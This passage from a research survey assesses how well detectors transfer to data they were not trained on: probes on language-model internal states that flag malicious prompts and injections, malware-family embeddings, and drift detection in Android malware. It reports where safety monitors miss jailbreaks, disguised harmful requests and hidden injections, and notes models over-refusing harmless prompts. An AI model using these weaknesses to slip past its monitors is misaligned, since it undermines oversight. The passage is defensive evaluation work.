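With Llama, the share of malicious–benign pairs that the probe ranks in the wrong order rises from 0.4 to 8.8 percent. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class, so the probe can often label a shuffled prompt by recognizing which dataset it came from, as Hua and colleagues' projection could.

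Accuracy also fell on datasets that contain both classes, though unevenly. On the official test portion of one dataset, which is half malicious, accuracy was 94.5 percent when the probe had trained on the rest of the dataset and 69.1 percent when it had not. For another dataset, the figures were 97.9 and 96.7 percent. The probe caught 90.8 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8 percent of those in HarmBench, although the two datasets have the same purpose.

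The ROC-AUC of 0.912 pools the scores of 17 separately trained probes, so it falls if a probe ranks prompts badly or if one probe's scores are generally higher than another's. Both problems occurred. Among the six mixed datasets, ROC-AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so no single threshold would have suited all of them.

The loss is much clearer at a low false-positive rate. When Fomin set the threshold so that 0.4 percent of prompts from the benign datasets raised an alarm, the probe on Llama caught 20.5 percent of the injections hidden in emails and documents and 11.5 percent of the password attacks. PromptGuard 2, an existing text classifier, caught 37.3 percent and 100 percent at the same false-positive rate. Its training data may have included similar attacks, but the comparison shows why a test should include an off-the-shelf alternative.

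Fomin also tried a prototype rule that compares Mahalanobis distances to the average malicious state and the average benign state. Its accuracy on left-out datasets was 76.0 percent, compared with 81.8 percent for the probe. It raised fewer false alarms on all five benign datasets but missed far more injected emails. A stricter threshold would have the same effect, so we can't tell from this experiment whether prototypes rank unfamiliar prompts worse.

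The probe's accuracy depends on which data is left out of training. When one of the two datasets of direct harmful requests was left out, the probe classified 71.1 percent of such requests correctly. When both were left out, the figure fell to 44.6 percent. For hidden injections, leaving out the whole category made almost no difference (62.3 against 61.6 percent). Accuracy also depends on the host model. On InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool results, the probe detected 98.9 percent of attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B, although the training prompts were the same.

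Two details suggest the true gap is somewhat larger. For the models other than Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin chose the layer by its accuracy on the left-out datasets, so the test data influenced the design. Also, 10.5 percent of the prompts, all of them benign, have an exact copy in another dataset, and leaving out one dataset doesn't remove the copies in the others.

### Malware families absent from training

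In *All Malware Looks Similar Until It Doesn't*, Fransén Björn and Oscarsson (2026) continued Klynne and Åqvist's work at Recorded Future with about two million malicious files from 330 families. They trained encoders with a triplet loss on 1,000 files from each of the 50 largest families. They used 20 other families to choose the settings and kept the remaining families with at least ten files for the final test.

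Their main measure is nearest-neighbour purity, with ten neighbours per file and families as the labels. They warn against comparing the purity of familiar families with that of new ones, because the two test sets contain different numbers of families and files, and purity tends to be higher when fewer files from other families are nearby. It is fairer to compare how much training changes purity on each set. The table gives purity in percent before training (on the raw measurements) and after training.

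| Input | Familiar families, raw | Familiar families, trained | New families, raw | New families, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements of the file | 81.5 | 93.0 | 74.4 | 73.7 |
| Measurements of its behaviour in a sandbox | 70.3 | 90.0 | 62.8 | 73.2 |
| Both | 82.9 | 96.1 | 75.6 | 79.7 |
| Both, near-copies removed | 60.4 | 79.1 | 44.2 | 43.6 |

With measurements of the file alone, training added 11.5 points on familiar families and nothing on new ones. Someone who tested only on new files from familiar families would have concluded that the encoder had learned a useful distance. With sandbox measurements, about half of the improvement carried over to new families, but the trained embedding still did slightly worse on them than the raw file measurements.

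The last row shows how much of the purity came from near-copies. Every file was unique, but many differed only slightly from another file in the same family. When Fransén Björn and Oscarsson removed one file from each pair with a cosine similarity above 0.99, only 6 percent of the files remained. Purity on new families fell sharply even without training, because searches had been finding near-copies of the same program, which doesn't require a good embedding. Training no longer raised purity on new families, although it raised the share of searches with at least one relative among the ten neighbours from 62.4 to 71.4 percent. The researchers tuned this last encoder on familiar families because too few new ones were left, which may have hurt its performance.

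Adapting a text encoder to malware reports improved its results on new families. The encoder read the sandbox reports directly, and in a test on 3,000 reports, purity rose from 44.6 to 57.3 percent. Training can therefore carry over to new families, but the gain was smaller than on familiar ones, where purity rose from 74.8 to 96.3 percent.

Deshagouni and colleagues changed the dataset and the families in separate experiments on images of malware files. An encoder trained on the MalImg collection found a nearest neighbour from the right family for 94.0 percent of MalImg's test images. An encoder trained on a different collection, MalNet, did so for 88.5 percent. Both were tested on the same images, so the drop of 5.5 points is a fairly clean measure of the effect of changing the training collection. However, the MalNet encoder had nearly eleven times as many training images, which may have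 offset part of that effect.

The 73.1 percent that they report for 17 new families can't be compared directly with the two earlier figures, because the families, the source of the files, the encoder, the loss and the way of drawing the images all changed at once. The new images show only the first 50,176 bytes of each file instead of the whole file. The team did not compare the result with a search on the raw images, which would be worth doing because Fransén Björn and Oscarsson found that raw measurements alone could achieve most of the performance.

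It is also unclear whether all 17 test families were new to the embedding. Deshagouni and colleagues found no image with the same hash, or digital fingerprint, in both the training and test sets. But they drew the images in the two sets differently, so the same file would normally produce images with different hashes, and the check would miss it. Different tools named the families in each collection, so a family could also appear in both sets under different names. One test family, Androm, has several other names. The number of training families is unclear too. The paper gives a total of 453, but its descriptions of the two training collections list only 47 and 25.

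### Which drops can be compared

The table sets four of the drops side by side, including the one that Zaro measured for an XGBoost classifier:

| Task | What changed | Measure | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website from one packet (ET-BERT) | Flows kept apart | Accuracy | 97.4% | 28.0% |
| Malicious prompts (Llama-3.1-8B) | Dataset | ROC-AUC | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Malware family from an image | Dataset | Correct nearest neighbour | 94.0% | 88.5% |
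| Attack flows (XGBoost) | Attack family | Attacks caught at an FPR of 1% | at least 99.9% | 40.2% |

Ranking these drops by size would be misleading. Guessing scores about 1 percent in the first and last rows but an ROC-AUC of 0.5 in the second, so the second has far less room to fall. The first row doesn't measure the effect of a new environment, since most of its drop comes from removing a leak. The second row may also understate a loss as serious as the one in the fourth, since the probe caught so few password attacks at a low FPR.

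Subtracting one score from another can mislead even within a single paper. The encoder that Deshagouni and colleagues trained on MalNet found the right family for 71.8 percent of MalNet's validation images and 88.5 percent of the images from MalImg. The score rose by 17 points in an unfamiliar environment because MalImg is easier, with fewer families and cleaner labels.

A comparison is sound when the test examples and the measure stay fixed and only one other thing varies. Fomin's four host models can therefore be compared with one another, as can the six encoders within each column of Zhao's table, and the raw and trained embeddings of the same new malware families. Qiu and Li's transfers between prompt benchmarks, with an average ROC-AUC of about 0.77, can't be compared directly with Fomin's results, which look better, because Qiu and Li trained their detectors on one benchmark rather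 than 16 and used different test prompts.

For intrusion detection, the most relevant test would train the encoder on labelled attacks and benign flows from one network, fix the threshold there, and then measure both error rates on another network. Neither Zaro's experiments nor those of Wilkie and colleagues do this, because their training and test flows come from the same network. The same software would have to compute the flow statistics for both networks, or the inputs would differ because of the software as well as the traffic. The tester should also report results for attack types that occur in both networks separately from results for those that occur only in the second, because a single figure would combine the effects of a new network and new attacks.

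### When every public dataset differs from the real setting

Leaving out one dataset at a time can reveal only the differences that exist among the datasets. If researchers recorded all of them in similar laboratories, a detector can pass every round and still fail on an office network. Fomin similarly argues that prompt datasets built by similar methods lead researchers to underestimate the performance gap in real use, and that datasets that don't resemble real traffic can make the estimate too high or too low.

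Public traffic datasets tend to be old. *SoK: Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that many studies rely on data from before 2018, which often contains unencrypted traffic or obsolete ciphers. TLS 1.3, the current encryption standard for web traffic, also hides parts of the opening exchange that older versions sent openly. Most of the proposed classifiers for encrypted traffic had mistakenly used unencrypted traffic. A detector trained on one such dataset and tested on another would be rewarded for reading content that it could no longer see in current traffic.

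Preparing the data removes further differences. Zhao and colleagues list models whose developers discard packets under 80 bytes, flows under two kilobytes or flows of fewer than six packets. An attacker who scans a network for open ports produces many connections of only a packet or two, so such a filter could delete the attack before the test begins. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping short packets and flows, and keeping the natural proportions of the classes in the test data even if the training data are balanced.

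The benign samples are often the weakest part of the data. Copyright makes it hard to collect ordinary programs on a large scale, so Fransén Björn and Oscarsson took theirs from one public collection, while the malware came from Recorded Future. In their plots, benign files from outside the training set grouped well away from malware. They decline to conclude that other benign software would do the same, since the encoder may have learned to recognise the collection. Their malware sample is also selective, because it excludes files without a family name, which probably include much of the new malware.

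Before relying on a detector, an operator can run it on local traffic with the threshold fixed and blocking turned off. Where attacks are rare, nearly all the alarms will be false, so the fraction of events flagged is an estimate of the local false positive rate. To estimate how many attacks the detector misses, the operator can stage attacks on the network and count how many it catches, but this covers only attacks that someone thought to stage.

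## Finding out which cues the embedding relies on

Local traffic and staged attacks can reveal that a detector fails in a new environment, but they don't reveal what it had learned in the old one. Often it had learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with maliciousness. The traffic models that recognised applications by their addresses and ports are an example. Four checks can help an investigator find such a cue:

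1. Train a trivial classifier, such as one that counts words, on the same data. If it does equally well, the test doesn't require anything deeper.
2. Write matched examples that keep the form of the malicious inputs but replace the harmful content.
3. Test the detector on benign examples with alarming vocabulary.
4. Remove a suspect part of the input and retrain.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, carried out all but the last of these on probes for malicious prompts.

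### Probes that missed most unfamiliar attacks

Wang and colleagues took a language model's internal state at the last token of each prompt, in the last layer. They trained each probe on one malicious dataset, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and on Alpaca, a benign collection of everyday instructions. No dataset contributed more than 500 prompts. On a held-back fifth of the same data, accuracy was 98.8 to 100 percent in all seven models. The team then tested the probes on Dolly, another benign collection, and on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the models:

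| Model and malicious training data | Familiar data | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
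| Qwen2.5-14B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Across all seven models, the probes recognised between 0 and 43.4 percent of the harmful requests. Larger models did not help, and the probes on Llama-3.1-70B recognised fewer harmful requests than those on the 8B version.

The form of the prompts may explain part of the failure. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions, so a probe could separate them by treating questions as malicious. Such a probe would classify the harmful instructions that make up AdvBench as benign. A test of different layers fits this explanation, because probes trained with BeaverTailsEval already reached 94 to 98 percent on familiar data in the first layer, where the model has hardly begun to combine the words of a prompt.

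### Counting words

For the first check, Wang and colleagues trained Naive Bayes classifiers, which estimate how much more common each word or short phrase is in malicious prompts than in benign ones. On familiar data their accuracy was 84 to 100 percent, and above 95 percent for most pairs of datasets. Word counts are therefore enough to separate malicious from benign prompts in most of these tests. The probes may still have relied on different cues, since two classifiers can both be nearly perfect for different reasons. Testing on unfamiliar data could have revealed a difference, but Wang and colleagues report Naive Bayes results only for familiar data.

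Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) made that comparison on 15 models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. Their test set has 2,248 requests whose wording suggests the wrong class. The harmful requests are disguised with slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreak stories, and the harmless ones contain the same jailbreak stories or one or two violent-sounding words. All the detectors in the table except Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier, were trained on the same 2,000 examples per class. For the last column, Mishra and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector flagged as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, a median of 4.5 percent.

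| Detector | ROC-AUC on reworded prompts | Harmful prompts caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24.1 |
| Word counts | 0.75 | 23.9 |
| Linear probe | 0.81 | 31.5 |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 0.79 | 32.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5 |

On familiar prompts, all these detectors had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.96. Latent Guard is a prototype rule that uses cosine similarity to compare a prompt's state in every layer with the average harmful and harmless states. On reworded prompts, it ranked prompts less accurately than word counts did in all 15 models. The linear probe ranked them more accurately than word counts, but only about as well as a classifier on embeddings from a small, separate text encoder, so the large model's internal states added little overall. They did help with persuasive arguments, where the probe's ROC-AUC was 0.11 higher than the embedding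 classifier's.

### The same sentence with harmless content

For the matched examples, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt and keep its grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful prompts and a benign dataset, then tested them on the rewrites. The probes classified only 8 to 37 percent of the rewrites correctly, so they flagged most of these harmless prompts as malicious. GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites, keeping their meaning but changing the phrasing. The table gives accuracy in percent, with Alpaca as the benign training data:

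| Model | Dataset | Original prompts | Harmless rewrites | Paraphrased rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the phrasing of harmful instructions instead of their meaning. Replacing the original classifier with logistic regression or a small neural network gave similar results on the rewrites, so the choice of classifier was not the cause.

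However, the rewrites are a very severe test. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sound or look like the original word, such as "book" for "bomb", so the new prompts share nearly all their text with the old ones and may not always make sense. The scores also suggest that most of the rewrites came from prompts in the training data. MaliciousInstruct, another of the datasets, has 100 prompts. If only the held-back fifth had been rewritten, its scores would all be multiples of 5 percent, but they include 11, 17 and 37. The probes were therefore probably tested on sentences almost identical to ones they had learned to classify as malicious, and the training data had no examples in which changing a single word reversed the label.

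The recovery after paraphrasing is also ambiguous because Wang and colleagues did not report how their probes classified harmful prompts paraphrased in the same way. The probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as benign, including most of the harmful ones, so paraphrasing may only have made the text unfamiliar. If paraphrased bomb instructions also passed as benign, the high accuracy on paraphrased bread recipes would not show that paraphrasing had fixed the problem.

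### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

XSTest is a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of the safe prompts as malicious. The probes evidently responded to words like "kill", which would have been good evidence of malice in their training data.

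Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on both the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest, so an alarming word was no longer enough to predict the label. Each test used one group of prompt types and its unsafe counterparts, all left out of training. The probes' average ROC-AUC ranged from 0.88 to 0.93 across four models, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. Probes can therefore learn something beyond vocabulary when vocabulary alone doesn't predict the training labels.

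That advantage was smaller on another dataset. Tsatsos trained the probes on all 450 XSTest prompts and tested them on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and benign ones that sound harmful. The probes' ROC-AUC was 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81 percent of the toxic prompts and 29 to 42 percent of the benign ones, but at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements about what counts as harmful.

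A detector can also fail near the boundary without learning any words. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, used no trained classifier at all. At each token of a prompt, they converted the model's state in an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next token and computed its entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Their score is the share of steps from one token to the next at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which is down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma. The table shows the average ROC-AUC for separating three sets of harmful prompts from benign ones:

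| Benign prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat and WildJailbreak | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |

The benign prompts in JailbreakBench cover the same subjects as the harmful ones. The score did worse than guessing on this set because it usually rated the benign prompts as more harmful. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score measures how a prompt is built, not whether it is harmful. Since it was nearly perfect with one benign set and reversed with another, it may well track something as simple as prompt length. The obvious next step is to compare it with a length or word-count baseline, which they did not do.

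Some of the labels are debatable too. JailbreakBench counts "Write an email that prompts a user for their login credentials" as benign, although a phishing attack could use that email. Other benign examples ask about disposing of hazardous medical waste or approaching the immigration authorities after overstaying a visa. An investigator therefore has to read the misclassified prompts before concluding that the detector is wrong.

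Benign prompts near the boundary don't always lie among the harmful ones, though. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) looked at harmless prompts that a model wrongly refuses. It plotted one layer's states along the direction that best separates refused harmful prompts from answered benign ones, and the wrongly refused prompts overlapped with the answered ones. So a model can refuse a harmless prompt that this measurement places on the harmless side.

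### Taking a suspect cue away

With a network flow, an investigator can delete a suspect field and retrain. The internal state of a language model has no named fields, so Fomin first had to find candidates for removal. He used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each state as a long list of features, most of them zero, in the hope that each feature represents one recognisable concept. His procedure was:

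1. Train a probe on the features from all datasets and record the weight w of each feature.
2. Leave out one dataset, retrain, and record the new weight w′.
3. Compute w′/w, repeat for every dataset, and keep the lowest ratio.
4. Call the feature a shortcut if that ratio is below 0.5.

If a feature's weight falls from 2 to 0.06 when one dataset is missing, its ratio is 0.03, and nearly all of its apparent value came from that dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights had ratios below the cut-off and so counted as shortcuts. The share depends on the cut-off, ranging from 14 percent at 0.3 to 56 percent at 0.7.

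Removing the 14 features changed ROC-AUC by only 0.1 percentage points. Fomin explains that other features took over their role, so he doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the poor results on new datasets. Although a collapse in performance after a cue is removed shows that the detector depended on it, an unchanged score doesn't rule out dependence, because the detector may now be using a redundant cue instead.

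Removal can also destroy useful information. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the model's state with 89 percent accuracy. When Fomin removed the 16 directions most useful for this, attack-detection accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points on average. It rose by 21 points on one set of injected emails and fell by 34 points on InjecAgent. Removing random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify a dataset evidently overlap with those that help identify an attack.

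Where a detector reads the model's state can affect which cues it relies on. Mishra and colleagues moved Latent Guard from the last token of the request to the last token before the reply. Trained on the original 200 prompts, it then caught 44 percent of harmful reworded prompts instead of 23 percent. But its score now largely followed the model's decision to refuse. On a separate test set, harmful prompts that the model refused scored higher than harmful prompts that it answered in 90 percent of comparisons, up from 71 percent at the earlier position. A detector that relies on this cue is least useful when a jailbreak succeeds, because the model is then about to comply.

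### Lost ranking or shifted threshold?

The results on HarmBench and AdvBench, which look worse than guessing, don't measure how well the probes rank harmful prompts above benign ones. Both test sets contain only harmful prompts, Dolly contains only benign ones, and the threshold was not adjusted after training. If all scores dropped by the same amount, the probes could miss this many harmful prompts and still rank prompts equally well.

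The benign and harmful test sets together limit how well each probe could have ranked the prompts. The probe on Gemma-3-27B trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10.2 percent of Dolly and nothing in HarmBench. A tenth of the benign prompts therefore outscored every harmful one, which a uniform shift in scores cannot explain. The order of the remaining prompts is unknown, so the ROC-AUC could be anywhere from 0 to 0.90. For Llama-3.1-8B trained with BeaverTailsEval and tested on AdvBench, the same reasoning gives a range of 0.36 to 0.92. Both probes had lost some of their ability to rank harmful prompts above benign ones, but we can't determine how much from the published accuracies.

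David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, measured ranking directly and trained on many more sources. They used 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts, and left out one at a time. They then compared the malicious prompts in each left-out dataset with one shared pool of benign prompts. The table shows their results for a linear probe:

| Host model | HarmBench, ROC-AUC | HarmBench, caught at 1% FPR | AdvBench, ROC-AUC | AdvBench, caught at 1% FPR |
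|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 24.2% | 0.983 | 77.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.891 | 31.0% | 0.987 | 60.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.851 | 16.8% | 0.980 | 21.0% |

The ranking is far better than would be expected from Wang's accuracies, although the probes still miss most of HarmBench when few false alarms are acceptable. The two studies differ in too many ways to credit the improvement to the number of datasets alone. For instance, when David and Fomin left out HarmBench, AdvBench was still in the training data, and Fomin's earlier work showed that this kind of overlap matters a lot. The scores in the table also come from separately trained probes whose scales differ somewhat, so David and Fomin trust differences between versions of a probe more than the absolute values.

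### Asking the model to classify

David and Fomin's main experiment changes the model's input. It builds on *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), in which Tillman and Mossing asked GPT-4o whether a passage contained something such as violence, then trained a probe on the model's internal state after the question. This "prompted probing" worked better than probing without the question, especially with few training examples or unfamiliar kinds of text.

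To find out which part of the question helps, David and Fomin added different short texts after the user's message and read the state at the end of each. The model's reply doesn't change, because the system discards the added text before the model answers. The table gives the change in ROC-AUC, in percentage points, relative to no added text:

| Added text | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
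| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify the input by its grammar | +2.0 | +0.9 | +2.3 |
| Classify the input by its length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The labels A and B have no stated meaning, yet they improved the ranking about as much as "malicious" and "benign" did. David and Fomin conclude that classifying matters more than the criterion used. However, classifying by length did not help on Llama. The gains from A and B can't come from alarming words in the added text, because that text contains none.

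The meaningless labels A and B were much less useful at a low false-positive rate. At a 1 percent rate on Llama, the share of attacks caught rose by 19.6 points with the real labels but fell by 8.4 points with A and B. On HarmBench, the probe caught 44.8 percent with the real labels, 4.5 percent with A and B, and 24.2 percent with no added text.

David and Fomin also tested a simpler rule. They computed the direction from the average benign state to the average malicious state, using all attack sources but one, and tested whether it separated the missing source from benign prompts. On Gemma, ROC-AUC rose from 0.74 without added text to about 0.93 with it. Without added text, the directions for different attack sources had an average cosine similarity of only 0.18, so each source differed from benign prompts in a largely different direction. Asking for a classification raised the similarity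 to 0.90, but any added text, even the fact about the ocean, produced the rise in ROC-AUC. Llama and Qwen already had ROC-AUCs of 0.93 and 0.96 without added text, which left little room for improvement.

A detector with one prototype per class relies on this same direction between two averages, so it would probably have transferred poorly on Gemma without added text. Gemma's activations already contained the information, however, since the trained probe averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.92 across the nine datasets without added text.

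### A missing concept or poor training data?

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the probes, not to the language models lacking a concept of harm. When they asked three models directly whether each prompt was malicious, the models answered correctly 96.5 to 100 percent of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. This argument is weaker than it looks, because these datasets are easy to tell apart by vocabulary. The models' answers on rewrites such as the bread recipe would be more informative, but Wang and colleagues don't report them.

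The probes that succeeded provide better evidence. Tsatsos's probes separated prompts that shared the same alarming words, and David and Fomin's ranked harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets fairly well. Each result suggests that the states contain information about harm beyond the words and phrasing of particular datasets. Wang's experiments show that their training data failed to isolate that information, a narrower conclusion than the title *False Sense of Security* suggests.

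The size of the training set is only part of the problem. Tsatsos used 450 prompts, probably fewer than many of Wang's training sets contained, but chose them so that vocabulary could not predict the label. More data of the same kind helps a trained classifier somewhat but barely helps a prototype rule. In the experiments by Mishra and colleagues, the best probe on the request's last token improved from 0.77 with 500 examples per class to 0.81 with 2,000. Latent Guard, which compares averages, improved only from 0.63 with 100 examples to 0.65 with 2,000.

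None of these probes has been shown to detect harm itself. Harmful requests also tend to share subjects, tone and types of task, and a classifier on ordinary sentence embeddings ranked the reworded prompts about as well as the probes did. David and Fomin also don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness. This is a reason to include pairs like those in XSTest as hard negatives when training an encoder, so that neither a word nor a sentence pattern is enough to get the label right.

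## Adapting the embedding when behaviour changes

An encoder that relies on the right cues in this year's software can still fail on next year's because of concept drift, a distribution shift that builds up over time in both classes. Malware authors add functions, disguise their code and write new families, while the developers of legitimate apps release updates and new products. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023), the F1 of a classifier trained on one year of Android apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Over seven years, a classifier without updates missed an average of 38 percent of malware.

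Keeping a detector current is a repeating cycle:

1. Find new samples that differ from the training data.
2. Choose some of them for an analyst to label.
3. Retrain the detector with the new labels.
4. Check that it still catches the malware it caught before.

Labels for new samples are scarce. *CITADEL* puts the number of new Android malware samples at nearly 300,000 a month. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that one analyst can review about 80 samples a day. At 21 working days a month, labelling them all would take nearly 180 analysts.

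*DRMD* (2025) describes two ways to handle uncertain samples. In active learning, analysts label them for the next round of training. With rejection, the detector does not classify them but quarantines them for manual inspection. Both need a measure of uncertainty, and a classifier's own confidence is a poor one. Its probabilities for the known classes always add up to 1, so a file from a new family can receive a high probability for one known family because it resembles that family more than the others.

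### Measuring how badly a sample fits

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, used distance instead of confidence, and later work on drifting malware built on their design. They trained an autoencoder with the pairwise contrastive loss added to its reconstruction error, counting two samples as alike if they belonged to the same class, such as a malware family. CADE then processes new samples as follows:

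1. For each class i, compute the average embedding (the centre) and the distance of every training example from it.
2. Find the median of these distances, d̃ᵢ, and their spread, MADᵢ = 1.4826 × median(|d − d̃ᵢ|). The constant makes the spread equal to the standard deviation if the distances are normally distributed.
3. For a new sample at distance dᵢ from the centre, compute the score Aᵢ = |dᵢ − d̃ᵢ| / MADᵢ.
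4. Flag the sample as drifting if its lowest score over all classes exceeds 3.5.
5. Rank the flagged samples by their distance to the nearest centre, so that analysts start with the strangest.

Suppose the training files of family A lie 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 from their centre. The median is 1 and the spread is 0.148. Family B is looser, with distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a median of 3 and a spread of 1.48. The table shows the scores of three new files:

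| File | Distance to A | Distance to B | Score for A | Score for B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 6.7 | 2.7 | not drifting |
| y | 2 | 10 | 6.7 | 4.7 | drifting |
| z | 0 | 9 | 6.7 | 4.0 | drifting |

File x is much closer to A, but only B is spread out enough to include it. CADE would still name A as the closest family to x, because it chooses that family by plain distance. File z lies exactly at A's centre, yet CADE flags it, because the absolute value in the formula makes an unusually small distance count the same as an unusually large one. The ranking would at least put z at the bottom of the analyst's list.

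Yang and colleagues tested CADE on 3,317 malicious Android apps from eight families, leaving one family at a time out of training. CADE's average F1 for finding the missing family was 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the same autoencoder without the contrastive loss and 0.80 for Transcend, an earlier drift detector. On network traffic with one of three attack types missing, CADE averaged 0.96, compared with 0.74 for the autoencoder and 0.65 for Transcend. These scores assume that the analyst stops at the best point in the ranked list, which nobody would know in advance. The Android test also contained no benign apps.

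Drift comes from changes in known families as well as from new families. On Windows malware from the security company Blue Hexagon, F1 fell from 0.97 with five known families to 0.87 with fifteen. Some new variants of the known families had drifted farther than the files from new families, so they counted as false alarms, though an analyst might still want to see them.

CADE also produces an explanation for each drifting file. It takes the training file nearest to the centre of the closest class and searches for a small set of its measurements that, when copied into the drifting file, bring the embedding as close to that centre as possible. With the Android family FakeDoc left out of training, replacing about 45 of 1,340 measurements reduced the average distance from 5.36 to 0.07. Replacing the same number at random left it at 5.42. In one FakeDoc app, many of the selected measurements concerned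 reading and sending text messages, which fits published reports that FakeDoc signs victims up for paid text services. The explanations worked less well on network traffic, where the replacements cut the distance from 11.7 to 2.3 but brought only 1.4 percent of the flows back within the known class's normal range.

Yang and colleagues also used CADE to choose training samples. A malware classifier trained on one collection of Android apps had an F1 of 0.70 on a slightly newer collection. Retraining it with 250 labelled apps from the newer collection raised the F1 to 0.94 when CADE selected the apps, but only to 0.71 when Transcend did. A random selection would have been a useful third comparison, because Transcend's choices barely helped.

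### Keeping new malware away from benign apps

CADE's loss pushes two malware families apart just as it pushes malware away from benign apps. Chen and colleagues found that this causes problems when most of the data are benign, as in real app stores. In a t-SNE plot of the embedding from an encoder trained with this loss, about half the apps from a new family, admogo, were inside or near the benign region.

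Their hierarchical loss uses both kinds of label. For a margin m, it trains the encoder to place

- two malicious apps from the same family as close together as possible
- two benign apps, or two malicious apps from different families, at most m apart
- a malicious and a benign app at least 2m apart.

Known families thus form small clusters within one larger malicious cluster. The loss can't determine where the encoder places an unfamiliar family, but it trains the encoder to find features that families share. In a second plot, the admogo apps fell within the malicious cluster.

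A small classifier on top of the embedding labels each new app malicious or benign, and a quantity called the pseudo-loss measures how uncertain that label is. To compute it, the system treats the label as correct, pairs the app with many training apps, and averages the contrastive loss over the pairs. Suppose m is 10 and the classifier labels an app malicious. The app should then lie within 10 of known malware from other families and at least 20 from benign apps. If those distances are 6 and 25, the app meets both conditions, and the pairs add nothing to the pseudo-loss. If they are 14 and 12, the app is 4 too far from the malware and 8 too close to the benign apps, so the pseudo-loss is high and an analyst should look at the app.

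Each month, analysts label the apps with the highest pseudo-loss, giving each a verdict and a family name, and the detector trains on the enlarged collection. Chen and colleagues found that continuing from the previous month's model often worked better than starting from random weights. They suspect this gives more influence to the new samples, which the old ones vastly outnumber.

They tested the system on the APIGraph collection of apps from 2012 to 2018, with 200 new labels a month. It missed 9 percent of malware with a false positive rate of 0.48 percent, while the best earlier active-learning method missed 14 percent with a false positive rate of 0.86 percent. In one setting, the new system needed an eighth as many labels for the same performance. Part of the advantage came from choosing better samples to label. When one malware family began to cause many misses, the system selected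 apps from that family for labelling, while the baseline did not.

Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024) rechecked these results in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*. They found that many test apps had exactly the same measurements as an app in the training data, even though the data was correctly split by date. When they removed these test apps, the contrastive method still performed better, but its lead shrank considerably on one of the two datasets. In a separate study of their own, removing apps that were nearly identical to training apps reversed the ranking of a graph neural network and a random forest.

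### Using unlabelled files

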